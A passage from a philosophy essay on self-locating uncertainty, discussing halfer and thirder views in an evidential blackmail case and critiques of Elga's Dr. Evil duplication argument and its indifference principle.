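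Under halfing, she learns nothing about termites from reading the letter, since some instance of her was going to read it either way. Paying is no longer evidence against termites, so she refuses, which is the best policy to choose in advance. Under thirding, paying still lowers her probability of termites by about 1.5 percentage points, which is worth nearly $15,000 to her. So in this case the uncertainty leads EDT to the best policy only if she is a halfer.

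A working password would harm the halfer, because once it proved that she was the original, EDT would recommend that she pay again.

A reader of the forum version, *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail problem*, objects that blackmail is a kind of violent attack and that attackers could single out the followers of any decision theory, so losing money to them wouldn't show that EDT is a bad theory. This is fair as a general warning, but the homeowner's problem is more specific, because she pays for news about termites and her payment does nothing to remove them.

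### The brain race

Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender but is "not entirely comfortable" with this. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state of mind as him, and arranging to torture any brain that surrendered. With 500 of them, he would have a 1 in 502 chance of being Dup and a 500 in 502 chance of being a brain that would be tortured for surrendering. The PDF could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga dislikes the thought that the fate of the Earth could depend on this "brain race".

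A referee objected that Dr. Evil believes the brains exist only because he remembers installing them, and that if he trusts this memory, he should also trust that he isn't one of them. Elga again answers that the memory shows only what Dr. Evil did, and doesn't show whether the one remembering it is Dr. Evil or a copy.

Some critics reject Elga's proof of the indifference principle but still find the principle reasonable. In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue that the proof is circular. If Al is initially 90% sure that he is Al, waking in the coma case should raise his credence in heads from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he already gives even odds to being Al. But they consider even odds a reasonable default, and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend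 in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) also justifies the principle by its plausibility, since the laws of probability don't imply it.

The threat can work even if Dr. Evil's credence in being Dup doesn't exactly equal his credence in being Dr. Evil. If torture is a hundred times as bad for him as losing his plans, he should surrender whenever his credence in being Dup is above 1/101. Adlam, who uses Dr. Evil as an example of purely self-locating uncertainty, would allow him a lower credence than that. Weatherson would let his credence be a wide range, which gives him little or no guidance on whether to surrender.

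Weatherson also points out a loophole in the principle as Elga states it, which is that it compares only completely specific situations. Suppose someone tells Dr. Evil about a new element whose half-life could be any of infinitely many values. He can then satisfy the principle by giving every completely specific situation the same credence, zero, and remain certain that he is on the moon. Weatherson thinks Elga should accept a stronger principle that closes the loophole.

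In another of Weatherson's cases, Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a die and torture him if it lands on 6. Otherwise he will make two duplicates of Odysseus, tell them the same story, and roll again to decide whether to torture both duplicates or make two duplicates of each. This continues until he tortures somebody. Anyone who hears the story has a 1 in 6 chance of torture on the next roll. But if the process ends with three Odysseuses, he tortures two of them, and if it ends with seven, he tortures four. He tortures more than half whatever the total. Indifference therefore seems to imply both that Odysseus's chance of torture is 1 in 6 and that it is more than half. Weatherson traces the conflict to the possibility, which has probability zero, that the duplication never ends.

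This paradox does not arise for Dr. Evil, because the PDF made only one duplicate and said so. He could still adopt Adlam's permissive view and refuse to surrender on the moon without being irrational. Dup, the duplicate in the laboratory, could also adopt that view and refuse, but the PDF would then torture him.
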